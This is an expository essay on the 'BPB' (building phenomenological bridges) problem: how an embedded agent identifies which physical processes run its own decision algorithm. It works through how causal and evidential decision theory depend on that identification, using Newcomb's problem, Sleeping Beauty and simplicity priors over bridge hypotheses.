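# The BPB problem: how an agent identifies the physical processes that run its own decision algorithm

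## An agent that is part of the world it reasons about

The BPB problem is an open problem in decision theory and the theory of learning. It concerns an agent that, like a person or a robot, is part of the physical world it reasons about, and that thinks of this world in purely physical terms, as particles in particular positions obeying particular laws. Before the agent can learn from an observation or work out what its choice would bring about, it has to identify which processes in that physical description are the agent itself. BPB stands for "building phenomenological bridges", a phrase from Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). Caspar Oesterheld argued in *Naturalized induction* (2017) that the two best-known theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both need a solution to the problem.

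People seldom notice the problem because each person has one body and no known duplicates. It starts to matter when the world may contain copies or simulations of the agent, or other agents very similar to it. It also matters to anyone trying to state a general rule for when a physical system counts as a particular reasoner.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

Most formal theories of rational action describe an agent that stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to work out which part of the game he is, because he is outside it.

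The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

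The second character in *Embedded Agency*, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She is smaller than it, her parts resemble its other parts, she can think about herself and alter herself, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like this embedded. Some of the problems embedded agents face come from their size: Emmy cannot hold a full model of the universe in her head, because her head is only a small part of the universe. The BPB problem would remain even if she had a complete and correct physical description of her world and unlimited time to study it, because she would still have to identify which of the processes described run her decision algorithm.

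Emmy might also find a second copy of herself, since an environment larger than the agent has room for another Emmy who runs the same source code and has had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether the first Emmy's decision controls one body or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

A small example shows how much Alexei relied on fixed channels. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes two machines, Alice and Everett, that take turns writing bits to each other's input tapes. Alice starts with four hypotheses, at 25% each: Everett always writes 0, he always writes 1, he repeats her last bit, or he reverses it. She writes 1 and gets 1 back. That rules out "always 0" and "reverses", and leaves the other two at 50% each. Alice never had to work out what her observation was in the physical world, because the wiring between the machines had already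 fixed that.

Bensinger calls such reasoners Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that a mind and a brain can each exist without the other. In every hypothesis Alice can entertain, Everett can affect her only by sending a bit, so she cannot represent the possibility that he will wipe her memory or crush her. The alternative is called naturalized induction. LessWrong (2014), the forum where most of this discussion has taken place, defines it in its wiki as the open problem of building a learner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in.

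### The type mismatch

Without the wiring, the agent has to relate observations in one format to world models in another. Its observations might be strings of bits or arrays of colour values. A world model is a complete hypothesis about the physical world, stated without reference to the agent's point of view, and it describes particles, fields or cells. Oesterheld describes this as a mismatch of types between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". To learn by Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability of its observation under each world model. If the observation is "0110" and the world model is a table of particle positions over time, 0110 doesn't appear in the table. Some of the particles may represent 0110 on one interpretation and something else on another, and nothing in the table marks which particles make up the agent.

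Writers on the subject often illustrate this with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In the most famous one, John Conway's Game of Life, cells are either live or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules are the world's entire physics, yet patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a large enough grid could contain a reasoner. Someone who knew the starting position and the rules would have a complete description of that world in terms of cells, but the description wouldn't show where the reasoner stops and its surroundings begin. Bensinger's example,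 an agent called Cai, also lives in a cellular automaton.

Bensinger argues that the agent cannot remove the mismatch by describing the world in the vocabulary of its senses. If it sees cyan and supposes that the world consists of cyan tiles, the shared word only hides the gap. The cyan that the agent perceives and the cyan that it hypothesizes are still different things, and it still needs a rule to get from one to the other.

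A more serious suggestion is that the gap comes from ignorance, and that an agent with a full physical understanding of itself could drop the bridge hypotheses. Bensinger took this up a few weeks later in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014). He argued that perceptions and hypotheses have different roles, because perceptions cause an agent to revise its hypotheses. Without perceptions the agent would have only frozen memories, and without hypotheses it would see a stream of colours and expect nothing from it. An agent that had both but no bridge between them would collect data and never use them. All of this is compatible with the mind being wholly physical, since a physical reasoner may still need two kinds of representation and a rule for translating between them. The argument seems right to me about learning, but it leaves open whether an agent could *choose* well without learning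 in this way. Bensinger himself allowed that an agent using updateless decision theory might.

### Three links between physics and the agent

A bridge hypothesis is a revisable belief that links parts of an agent's world model to its observations, computations or choices. An agent may need such a belief in three places.

One link runs from the environment to observation. When a camera outputs "red", the agent infers that light of a certain wavelength has struck a certain surface. Scientists check this link when they calibrate an instrument.

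An agent can also start from its hardware and work out what computation it runs. Bensinger imagines a machine that puts its own transistors under a microscope, finds that each is at either a positive or a negative voltage, and only has to work out which voltage is the 1 and which is the 0. Humans had more to work out. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and it took centuries of opening heads and examining tissue before anyone could conclude that the brain does the thinking.

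The remaining link is between the agent's decisions and its physical actions. *Bridge Collapse* describes a simple agent with one sensor on its left side and one motor on its right. It can come to believe that its decisions correspond to what happens in the motor, and that if the motor breaks, its decisions will stop having their usual effects.

An instance is a physical process that runs the agent's algorithm, and implementation is the relation between that process and the algorithm. The BPB problem is mainly the problem of identifying which processes are instances. An agent that knows which hardware runs its algorithm can find its sensors and motors by following the wires. If it has two candidates for its hardware, it also has two candidate sets of sensors and motors.

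A designer could try to build the links in as axioms so that the agent does not have to work them out. Bensinger objects that designers do not know the links for certain either, and that an agent whose hardware changed could not revise links that no longer held.

The word "phenomenological" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the whole problem depends on consciousness. Bensinger uses "phenomenology" to mean an agent's models of its own introspected experiences, and an unconscious machine could have such models. A reply under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* points out that people hold beliefs they are not currently experiencing, and suggests the term "computational bridge hypothesis" for a belief about how such states relate to physics. That term would have fitted the later debate better.

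### Where the problem enters decision theory

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. The expected utility of studying is the probability of passing if she studies times the value of studying and passing, plus the probability of failing if she studies times the value of studying and failing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) interpret the "if" in these probabilities differently.

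EDT evaluates an act using ordinary conditional probability, based on what the agent would believe about the world if it learned that it had performed the act. CDT counts only what the act causes. The Alignment Forum article *Causal decision theories* describes CDT's procedure as imagining that only one's physical act changes and then running the laws of physics forward from there.

The standard case in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor fills two boxes before a person chooses whether to take one or both. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99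 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent following EDT takes only the opaque box. Under CDT, taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that the million is there, because the choice cannot alter what is in the opaque box, so an agent following CDT takes both.

In the notation that Oesterheld uses, A is the set of available acts, U the agent's utility function, W the set of world models, and o everything the agent has observed. The two theories then read:

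EDT: choose the a in A that maximizes Σ P(w | a, o) · U(w), summing over all w in W.

CDT: choose the a in A that maximizes Σ P(w | do(a), o) · U(w), summing over all w in W.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means intervening to set the act to a, as opposed to learning that it was a.

Both formulas look complete, and for Alexei they would be. For Emmy they have a hole in them. Bayes' rule splits the probability in the EDT formula into parts:

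P(w | a, o) = P(a | w, o) · P(w | o) / P(a | o), where P(w | o) = P(o | w) · P(w) / P(o).

The prior P(w) poses no special problem, since an agent can weigh world models by their simplicity, for example, without locating itself in them. But P(o | w) is the probability that *the agent* observes o if w is the actual world, which can't be computed without specifying which process in w, if any, is the agent. P(w | o) is therefore undefined until we specify which worlds contain the agent observing o. P(a | w, o) has the same problem, because it depends on what the agent's process does next. CDT also requires P(w | o), as well as a specification of where in w to intervene to set the act.

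Oesterheld gives an example with five world models, w₁ to w₅, which might be cellular automata and which each have a prior of 1/5. The first two contain no agents, w₃ contains agents but none that observes o, and w₄ and w₅ each contain exactly one agent that observes o. After the agent observes o, it assigns probability 1/2 each to w₄ and w₅ and zero to the rest. If the agent in w₄ then performs a₁ and the agent in w₅ performs a₂, then P(w₄ | a₁, o) = 1 and P(w₅ | a₂, o) = 1, so an EDT agent that prefers w₄ performs a₁.

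The example's result depends on how the second step sorts the worlds, and the example simply supplies that sorting. Suppose w₃ instead contains a machine that does much of what the agent does, but more crudely and on different hardware, and that something in its memory could be read as o. If the machine counts as the agent observing o, the three remaining worlds get 1/3 each. If it does not, w₃ stays at zero. The physical description of w₃ is exactly the same in both cases. Oesterheld grants that some cases are easy, since a world of nothing but rocks contains no agents, but he sees no obvious way to state the general rule.

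Some of the difficulty of fitting an embedded agent into decision theory depends on the choice of formalism. In Leonard Savage's framework, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, which is very close to Alexei's controller. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, in *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025), argue that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework better suits an agent that is part of the physical world, because it can accommodate the agent's model of itself and does not force the agent to consider things it takes to be impossible. This helps the agent represent its own acts as facts among other facts, but an agent whose world models mention only particles would still have to translate "I perform a" into a statement about particles.

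### How the problem got its name

Bensinger's 2013 essay grew out of a Facebook exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote down his thoughts on the problem and answered questions for several hours. Bensinger then worked out how to present the material as a series of posts, and Yudkowsky and others commented on the drafts. The series covered open problems in what its writers called Friendly AI. According to a note under the essay, the aim was to get such problems written up while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

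Bensinger treated the problem as one about induction. His agents go wrong by making false predictions, or by failing to foresee how damage to their hardware would affect them. Commenters soon connected the problem to decision theory, objecting that updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its prior to choose a whole policy instead of first ruling out worlds by observation, needs no explicit bridges.

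Oesterheld made the problem his main subject in September 2017. He adopted Bensinger's phrase, shortened it to BPB, and placed the problem inside the expected-utility formula. In this formulation, two agents can agree about every physical fact and share the same goals and decision theory, yet choose differently because they disagree about which processes are instances of them. He used the phrase again a month later in the title of *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), which his colleague Johannes Treutlein shared on the Alignment Forum in November.

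### Which processes are instances, and how to weigh them

Self-locating uncertainty is a neighbouring problem that is easy to confuse with this one. It is uncertainty about which of several processes in a world one is, rather than about what the world is like. Suppose Emmy learns that an engineer copied her overnight and put the two Emmys in identical rooms, one on the ground floor and one upstairs. She may know the whole physical state of the building and still not know which floor she is on. Newcomb's problem can also produce this uncertainty. If the predictor predicts by running a detailed simulation of the chooser, then the chooser, looking at the two boxes, cannot be sure that she is not the simulation. Oesterheld notes that taking both boxes then gains her $1,000 if she is the real chooser and costs $1 million if she is the simulated one.

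Anthropics is the study of how to reason in such situations, and in particular how the number of observers should affect one's beliefs. Suppose two world models have equal priors, and the first contains one instance of the agent observing o while the second contains three. On one view, the observation only rules out worlds with no such instance, so the two worlds stay at 1/2 each. On another, the self-indication assumption, each world's prior is weighted by its number of such instances, so the probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4. Philosophers have debated this for decades. Demski and Garrabrant list anthropic reasoning and naturalized induction as separate problems, and Oesterheld also sets anthropics aside before turning to BPB.

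They are right to separate them, because both anthropic views take as given that one process runs the agent's algorithm in the first world and three do in the second. If two of those three processes do not run it, the self-indication assumption also gives each world a probability of 1/2. If none of the three runs it, the second world has probability zero on both views.

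## How causal and evidential decision theory depend on who counts as the agent

Oesterheld's five-world example looks like ordinary updating. After observing o, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of w₄ and w₅. If it follows EDT and prefers w₄, it performs a₁ rather than a₂, because the agent in w₄ performs a₁.

The agent needed a bridge hypothesis at every step. It could rule out w₁ and w₂ only because it believed that nothing in them runs its algorithm. To rule out w₃, it had to read the memories of the agents there and find no record of o. To give w₄ and w₅ equal probability, it had to count the processes observing o and find one in each. Under the self-indication assumption, a second such process in w₄ would raise the probability of w₄ to 2/3.

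Choosing the act required a further bridge, from decisions to physical movements. Suppose the worlds are cellular automata, and the process in w₄ ends by making a certain cell live while the process in w₅ ends by leaving it dead. The agent should choose a₁ if a live cell counts as performing a₁, and a₂ if it counts as performing a₂, even though the cells and utilities are the same on both readings.

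*Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* calls the rule for dropping worlds indirect conditionalisation and lists seven publications from 1997 to 2010 that defend some version of it. The agent first rules out every world in which its evidence is not true at any point. In each remaining world, it then places itself at the point where the evidence is true. The rule assumes that the agent can find this point, and in a table of cells, finding it is the BPB problem.

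A CDT agent also has to know where to intervene. The history of w₄ contains only a₁, so someone has to specify which cells to change to get a₂.

### One Button Per Agent

Oesterheld wrote two small problems to show how much can depend on a single bridge. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility and agent 2's button destroys 50. The decision-maker, Emmy, knows that agent 1 is an instance of her, but she cannot tell from what she sees which room she is in.

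Let p be her credence that she is agent 2. CDT has her count only the effects of her own button and hold the other agent's choice fixed, so pressing is worth

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−50) = 1 − 51p.

Emmy presses if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. The bridge hypothesis determines p. If agent 2 is not an instance of her, p is zero and pressing is worth +1. If agent 2 is an instance of her and she splits her credence equally between the two rooms, p is 1/2 and pressing is worth −24.5.

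Emmy may also be unsure whether agent 2 is an instance. If she gives this probability q and again splits her credence equally among instances, then p = q/2 and she presses if q is below 2/51, or about 3.9%. This figure assumes that finding herself in a room does not change q. If she applied the self-indication assumption to her bridge hypotheses, the hypothesis with two instances would get double weight, q would become 2q/(1 + q), and the threshold would fall to 1/50. It is not obvious that she should apply it, because people normally use it to compare worlds with different numbers of observers, whereas her two hypotheses describe the same two rooms with the same atoms in the same places.

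Under EDT, by contrast, Emmy's choice depends only on how strongly her action is correlated with agent 2's. Suppose she is sure that she is agent 1, and let Δ be the amount by which her pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Pressing is then worth 1 − 50Δ, so she presses only if Δ is below 0.02. If the two agents nearly always act alike, Δ is close to 1 and pressing is worth about −49. She then doesn't press, even if she is certain that agent 2 is somebody else or a machine with no inner life.

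EDT does not escape the bridge entirely even here, because the correlation may be weak. If Emmy has credence p of being agent 2, and her choice is equally good evidence about the other agent's choice whichever of the two she is, EDT values pressing at

1 − 50Δ − 51p(1 − Δ).

This is the CDT formula when Δ = 0. When Δ = 1, the credence p drops out and the value is −49 whoever she is. Between these extremes, the value depends on both p and Δ. At Δ = 0.01, for example, she presses only if p is below about 1%.

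### One Button Per World

Correlation doesn't help when the bridge determines which worlds are still possible. One Button Per World has two possible worlds, each with one agent and one button. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit of utility, and the button in world 2 destroys 50. Emmy knows that the agent in world 1 is an instance of her, and she starts with equal priors for the two worlds.

If the agent in world 2 is also an instance, the deciding agent's observation fits both worlds, each keeps probability 1/2, and pressing is worth −24.5. CDT and EDT agree on this value if pressing gives no evidence about which world is actual, which is the case when the agents in the two worlds choose alike. If the agent in world 2 is not an instance, the deciding agent's observation rules out world 2, and both theories value pressing at +1. An EDT agent then gives world 2 probability zero, so how closely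 the agent there resembles her doesn't affect the value she assigns to pressing.

When a reader asked whether "isn't actual" only meant that Emmy is not in world 2, Oesterheld replied that he meant world 2 does not exist. So Emmy draws a strong conclusion, about which physical universe is real, from a definition of what counts as running her algorithm.

Suppose again that Emmy gives probability q to the bridge. Of the four combinations of world and bridge, her observation rules out only world 2 without the bridge. World 1 keeps its prior weight of 1/2 and world 2 keeps q/2, which rescale to 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). Pressing has expected value (1 − 50q)/(1 + q), so both theories recommend it if q is below 2%. No world contains more than one instance, so the self-indication assumption and its rival give the same figure. The calculation assumes that Emmy updates her probabilities for the world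 and the bridge together. If she held q fixed and averaged the values of pressing with and without the bridge, the expected value would be 1 − 25.5q and the threshold would be 3.9%.

Joint updating also raises the probability of the bridge hypothesis from q to 2q/(1 + q), for example from 50% to 67%. The increase would be the same whatever Emmy had seen, as long as the agent in world 2 was in the matching state. A bridge hypothesis that counts more processes as Emmy places her in more of the possible worlds, so the fact that she observes anything at all is evidence for it. An agent that reasons this way therefore tends to identify other processes as instances of itself, even when it has learned nothing about them.

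For a second agent that always chooses as Emmy does, the value of pressing compared with not pressing comes out as follows.

| Problem | Second agent | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | an instance | −24.5 | −49 |
| One Button Per Agent | not an instance | +1 | −49 |
| One Button Per World | an instance | −24.5 | −24.5 |
| One Button Per World | not an instance | +1 | +1 |

The payoffs are lopsided, which affects how worrying the examples are. Anyone who gives the bridge even a 5% chance leaves the button alone in every version, so two people would have to disagree quite sharply to choose differently. In general, if pressing gains g when Emmy is agent 1 and loses L when she is agent 2, a CDT agent presses when p is below g/(g + L). With a loss of 3 instead of 50, the threshold for p is 1/4 and the threshold for q is 1/2, and reasonable people could easily fall on opposite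 sides of these thresholds. With a loss of a million, p has to be below about one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that there is no bridge.

### Newcomb's problem when the chooser may be the simulation

One Button Per Agent is essentially Newcomb's problem in other clothes, as Oesterheld noted. Agent 1 corresponds to the person in front of the boxes, agent 2 to a simulation that the predictor runs, and pressing to taking both boxes. Let r be the chooser's credence that she is the simulation. For a CDT agent, taking only the opaque box beats taking both by

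r · $1,000,000 − (1 − r) · $1,000,

which is positive once r exceeds 1/1001. At r = 1/2 the advantage is $499,500, the figure that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* So a CDT agent that thinks there is even a 0.2% chance that it is the simulation takes one box.

This works only if the simulated chooser cares about the real chooser's money. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal wrote that either the simulated "you" must have sympathy for the real one, or "you" must have meant to give the money to charity anyway. Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the idea independently in a 2005 blog post. In *The Ghost in the Quantum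 Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson called the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that doing it reliably would require a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

Neal returned to the problem in August 2026 with *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, which separates two ways a predictor might work. The first is to use statistical patterns, based on an examination of the participant and perhaps facts such as age or school grades. This is possible with present technology, and Neal argues that the participant should then take both boxes. The second is to simulate the participant's thoughts, which he thinks is the only way to get nearly perfect predictions. On a functionalist view of consciousness, participants then cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, so CDT recommends taking one box. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem.

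His distinction also shows how much CDT's recommendation depends on the bridge. Two predictors could each be right 90% of the time for different reasons. The first uses statistics. The second simulates the chooser perfectly but has a careless assistant, a figure from Neal's earlier paper, who fills the box wrongly one time in ten. An EDT agent takes one box in both cases, because with these prizes EDT recommends it whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A CDT agent takes two boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second, although the cases differ only in whether some process in the predictor's office is an instance of the chooser.

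That is fine as long as someone can tell the two kinds of predictor apart. But a predictor might use a rough model of the chooser's reasoning that copies some steps faithfully and replaces others with averages. CDT does not specify how rough the model can be before the chooser should stop thinking that she might be it. Cooper and colleagues consider a much more generous bridge, on which only behaviour or function counts, so the chooser should identify even with a prediction that involves no literal simulation. A CDT agent who accepted this bridge could take one box against a perfect predictor of either kind.

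### Counting the instances

The cases so far have involved either one simulation or none. The anthropic disagreement arises again when the number is uncertain. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right only 75% of the time because he tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the chooser and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is therefore one instance of the chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

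This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her only on Monday, and on tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Halfers think that on waking she should give heads probability 1/2, since she knew she would wake either way. Thirders think she should give it 1/3, since only a third of the possible awakenings follow heads. In the 75% problem, a halfer gives probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder gives 1/3.

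With the usual prizes, CDT and EDT agents both take one box. Their choices can differ if the transparent box holds $400,000. The best policy to fix in advance is then to take one box, which yields $750,000 on average, against $650,000 for taking both. A CDT agent who is a thirder takes one box, since 1/3 · $1,000,000 exceeds 2/3 · $400,000. A CDT agent who is a halfer compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes both. Under EDT, it is instead the halfer who agrees with the best advance policy at every prize. The EDT thirder keeps taking one box until the transparent box holds about $667,000, although taking both becomes the better policy at $500,000.

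Rachael Briggs proved a general version of this pairing in 2010 using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, recounts one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet for 15 that pays 30 on tails. At each awakening she buys a bet for 10 that pays 20 on heads. If she buys them all, she loses 5 whichever way the coin falls. A halfer following CDT considers the awakening bet fair at even odds. A halfer following EDT turns it down because she expects that on tails she would buy it twice and lose 20. A thirder following CDT also turns it down, because she thinks heads is only half as likely as tails.

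In Briggs's proof, as Conitzer restates it, the safe combinations accept a bet when

Σ Cr(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0,

where the sum runs over possible worlds W, Cr(W) is the halfer's credence in W, X(W) is the bet's net payout there, and N(W) is the number of times Beauty wakes in W. For the CDT thirder, N(W) enters through her credences. For the EDT halfer, it enters because she counts the payout once for each awakening. Later work has kept the pairing: Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study generalized versions of these two combinations as solution concepts. And *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, answers Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

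The agent still needs a bridge, because N(W) is a count of instances. Suppose that on Tuesday the experimenters leave Beauty asleep and run a machine that does roughly what her brain does and can buy a bet on her account. If the machine's run counts as an awakening, N is 2 on tails and the sum for Hitchcock's second bet is ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −5. If it does not count, N is 1 and the sum is zero. Briggs's result shows how a rational agent should use the count once she has it. The Sleeping Beauty story stipulates the count, since everybody agrees that the woman who wakes on Tuesday is Beauty.

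### Why CDT depends on the bridge more

A CDT agent treats a process's behaviour as under its control only if it thinks it might be that process. An EDT agent also takes into account any process whose behaviour its choice is evidence about. So an EDT agent that has misidentified its copies may still act well if it has noticed that they behave as it does, whereas a CDT agent in the same position will not.

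Cooper and colleagues formalize this difference. They describe a decision problem by its states, the results of acting in each state, the utilities, and a set of "dependants". A dependant is a part of the environment whose policy is a specified function of the agent's policy. This description is enough to calculate which policy is best in advance, in the evidential sense. They point out that it isn't enough to determine what an ordinary CDT agent would do, because it leaves out the observations the agent would use to judge which states it might be in.

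One of the two inputs can change while the other stays the same. In one of their examples, twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. Each twin's choice is still as good a guide to the other's as it was before they put on the shoes. But each can now see that she isn't the other, so a CDT agent no longer has any reason to cooperate.

A CDT theorist might respond by working backwards, basing the agent's credence that it is a given process on how strongly that process depends on the agent. Cooper and colleagues develop this idea and prove that, when the dependence is differentiable, the best policy to choose in advance is among those that CDT permits given these credences.

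The credences themselves are peculiar, though. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses on two separate awakenings. Theodora's probability of cooperating varies as if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Counting six simulations and one real Dorothea, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of these simulations. But a model in which Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it fits her behaviour equally well, and it makes the probability 8/9. Since adding the ignored simulations changes the credence but not the policies CDT permits, it is difficult to regard 6/7 as a belief about where Dorothea is.

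The result also shows only that CDT permits the best policy. In Dorothea's case, the best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, but CDT also permits her to defect outright or to cooperate with probability of about 0.36, the worst available policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the dependence jumps instead of varying smoothly, no such repair always works if it must give some credence to being an exact copy that may exist and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

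EDT depends less on the bridge than CDT does, but Conitzer used a variant of Sleeping Beauty to show that this can expose an agent to a sure loss. Beauty wakes on both days. On Monday a coin makes her room white or black. On Tuesday a second coin makes it either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. In a white room she gives probability 2/3 to the second coin having come up "opposite", in which case she wakes in a black room on the other day. Whenever the room is white or black, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 on "opposite". A CDT agent expects 22 back and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts here she also accepts in the black room, since colour is no reason to choose differently. She values accepting at 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4, so she buys the bet. If she also buys a bet before the experiment that costs 20 and pays 42 on "grey", she loses 2 whatever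 happens.

Her mistake is to draw the boundary around herself in two different ways. When she evaluates the bet, she includes the decisions she makes in black rooms. When she updates on seeing white, she counts only white-room awakenings as places where she might be, so she leaves out the one world in which a bet in a black room would have lost money. Conitzer shows that this can also happen to separate people, using the example of two Beauties who are psychological twins, sit in different rooms and share a bank account. He thinks the argument seriously weakens the case for EDT, though he grants that a sure loss is less clearly irrational for two agents than for one.

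This counts against EDT with updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes that theory from an updateless version, in which how the agent updates on its own existence makes no difference. Oesterheld's own proposal goes further and has the agent treat itself as existing in every possible world. He does not think CDT can do the same, at least if causation means physical causation, because an agent that exists only as a fiction has no physical effects.

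### Is the dependence a defect?

A defender of CDT can reply that every decision theory needs a description of the problem. A surgeon can't use CDT to find out which artery is blocked, and this isn't considered a flaw in the theory. Neal treats Newcomb's problem similarly, arguing that CDT gives a sensible answer once the predictor's workings are specified concretely. On this view, the description must also include which processes are instances of the agent, and philosophers of mind or engineers can find that out.

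The reply is right that needing an input is not a fault. It also shows that the button problems do not refute CDT, because CDT gives a definite and defensible answer once someone specifies whether agent 2 is an instance. But while the surgeon can look for the artery, Emmy can know where every atom in both rooms is and still not know whether agent 2 counts as her, so it isn't clear what further investigation would help. Oesterheld suspects that there is no fact of the matter, because he sees no way to test whether a given process implements a given algorithm.

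Emmy also can't rely on someone else to write the description. Decision theorists state at the start of a problem that "you know that agent 1 is an instance of you", but an embedded agent has to work this out for itself, using only its world models and observations.

The defender might say that priors and utilities are in the same position. An agent can't learn from experiments what to value or how probable a world was before any evidence, yet all expected-utility theories use both. Oesterheld made a similar comparison when a commenter objected that, if no process objectively runs an algorithm, no decision theory can be objectively correct. He agreed that the BPB problem implies some relativism about decision theory, and suggested that decision theories might be like priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which also have to be taken as starting points.

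Disagreements about what counts as the agent are only partly like disagreements between priors. Two agents with different priors over the weather will usually converge if they watch the sky for long enough, but two who disagree about whether the machine in world 2 is an instance of them may never converge, even if they see exactly the same things, because nothing they see bears on that question. Utilities are a closer match, because people can differ over them permanently without either being wrong about the facts. But most people who worry about whether they are the simulation think they are asking a factual question, not one whose answer is up to them.

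## Choosing among bridge hypotheses by simplicity

When two theories fit the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. An embedded agent could apply this preference to bridge hypotheses by writing each one down, measuring its length and giving more credence to the shorter ones. Emmy could then assign a numerical credence to the hypothesis that agent 2 is an instance of her, even though her observations give no evidence either way.

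### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger's agent Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). Its first four observations are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the fifth. Cai believes that it is the black tile at the centre of a 3×3 grid, that every tile is white, grey or black, and that tiles affect each other only across a shared edge. It therefore takes the patches to correspond to its four neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east.

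Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps the swapping rule and drops the rest of the physics. It makes up for this with an exception in the bridge, under which a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

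Applying the rules by hand shows how both hypotheses fit the four observations. The bottom row and Cai stay black throughout, so the table lists only the other five tiles, in order from the western tile, across the top row, to the eastern tile (w = white, g = grey, b = black).

| Step | Cai sees | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w w g | w w w w g |
| 2 | CYYY | w w w g w | w w w g w |
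| 3 | CYCM | w w b w g | w w g w g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w w g w | w g w g w |
| 5 | CYCM under A, CMCM under B | w w b w g | g w g w g |

The two grids are identical until step 3, when Cai first sees cyan to the north. Under A, the northern tile has turned black, while under B it has turned grey and Cai misperceives it. By step 4 this difference has put an extra grey tile in B's upper left corner, where Cai can't see it, and at step 5 the grey reaches the western tile. A predicts yellow there and B predicts magenta, so one more observation will rule out at least one of them.

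Both hypotheses assume that Cai is the central tile. But a single black tile can't do Cai's reasoning, so either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world is much more complex than Cai supposes. The colour rules cover only the link from the environment to Cai's observations. A bridge from Cai's computations to whatever runs them would be far longer, and Bensinger doubted that the human version would ever be short enough to fit on a T-shirt.

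### Charging for physics and bridge together

Bensinger describes two ways to get the balance wrong. If the agent allows bridges of any complexity, it can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom of the apricot to some complex experience. If it requires bridges to be extremely simple, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because the bridge can then be the simple rule that whatever exists is experienced.

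The obvious remedy is a prior that penalizes the total length of the hypothesis:

P(physics, bridge) ∝ 2^−(length of physics + length of bridge).

Each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior. Suppose hypothesis F takes 300 bits for its physics and 40 for its bridge, while hypothesis G takes 250 and 110, and both fit everything the agent has seen. The totals are 340 and 360 bits, so F's prior is 2^20 times G's, about a million times higher. An agent that ignored the length of the bridge would compare 300 with 250 and favour G by 2^50 to 1, about a quadrillion to one.

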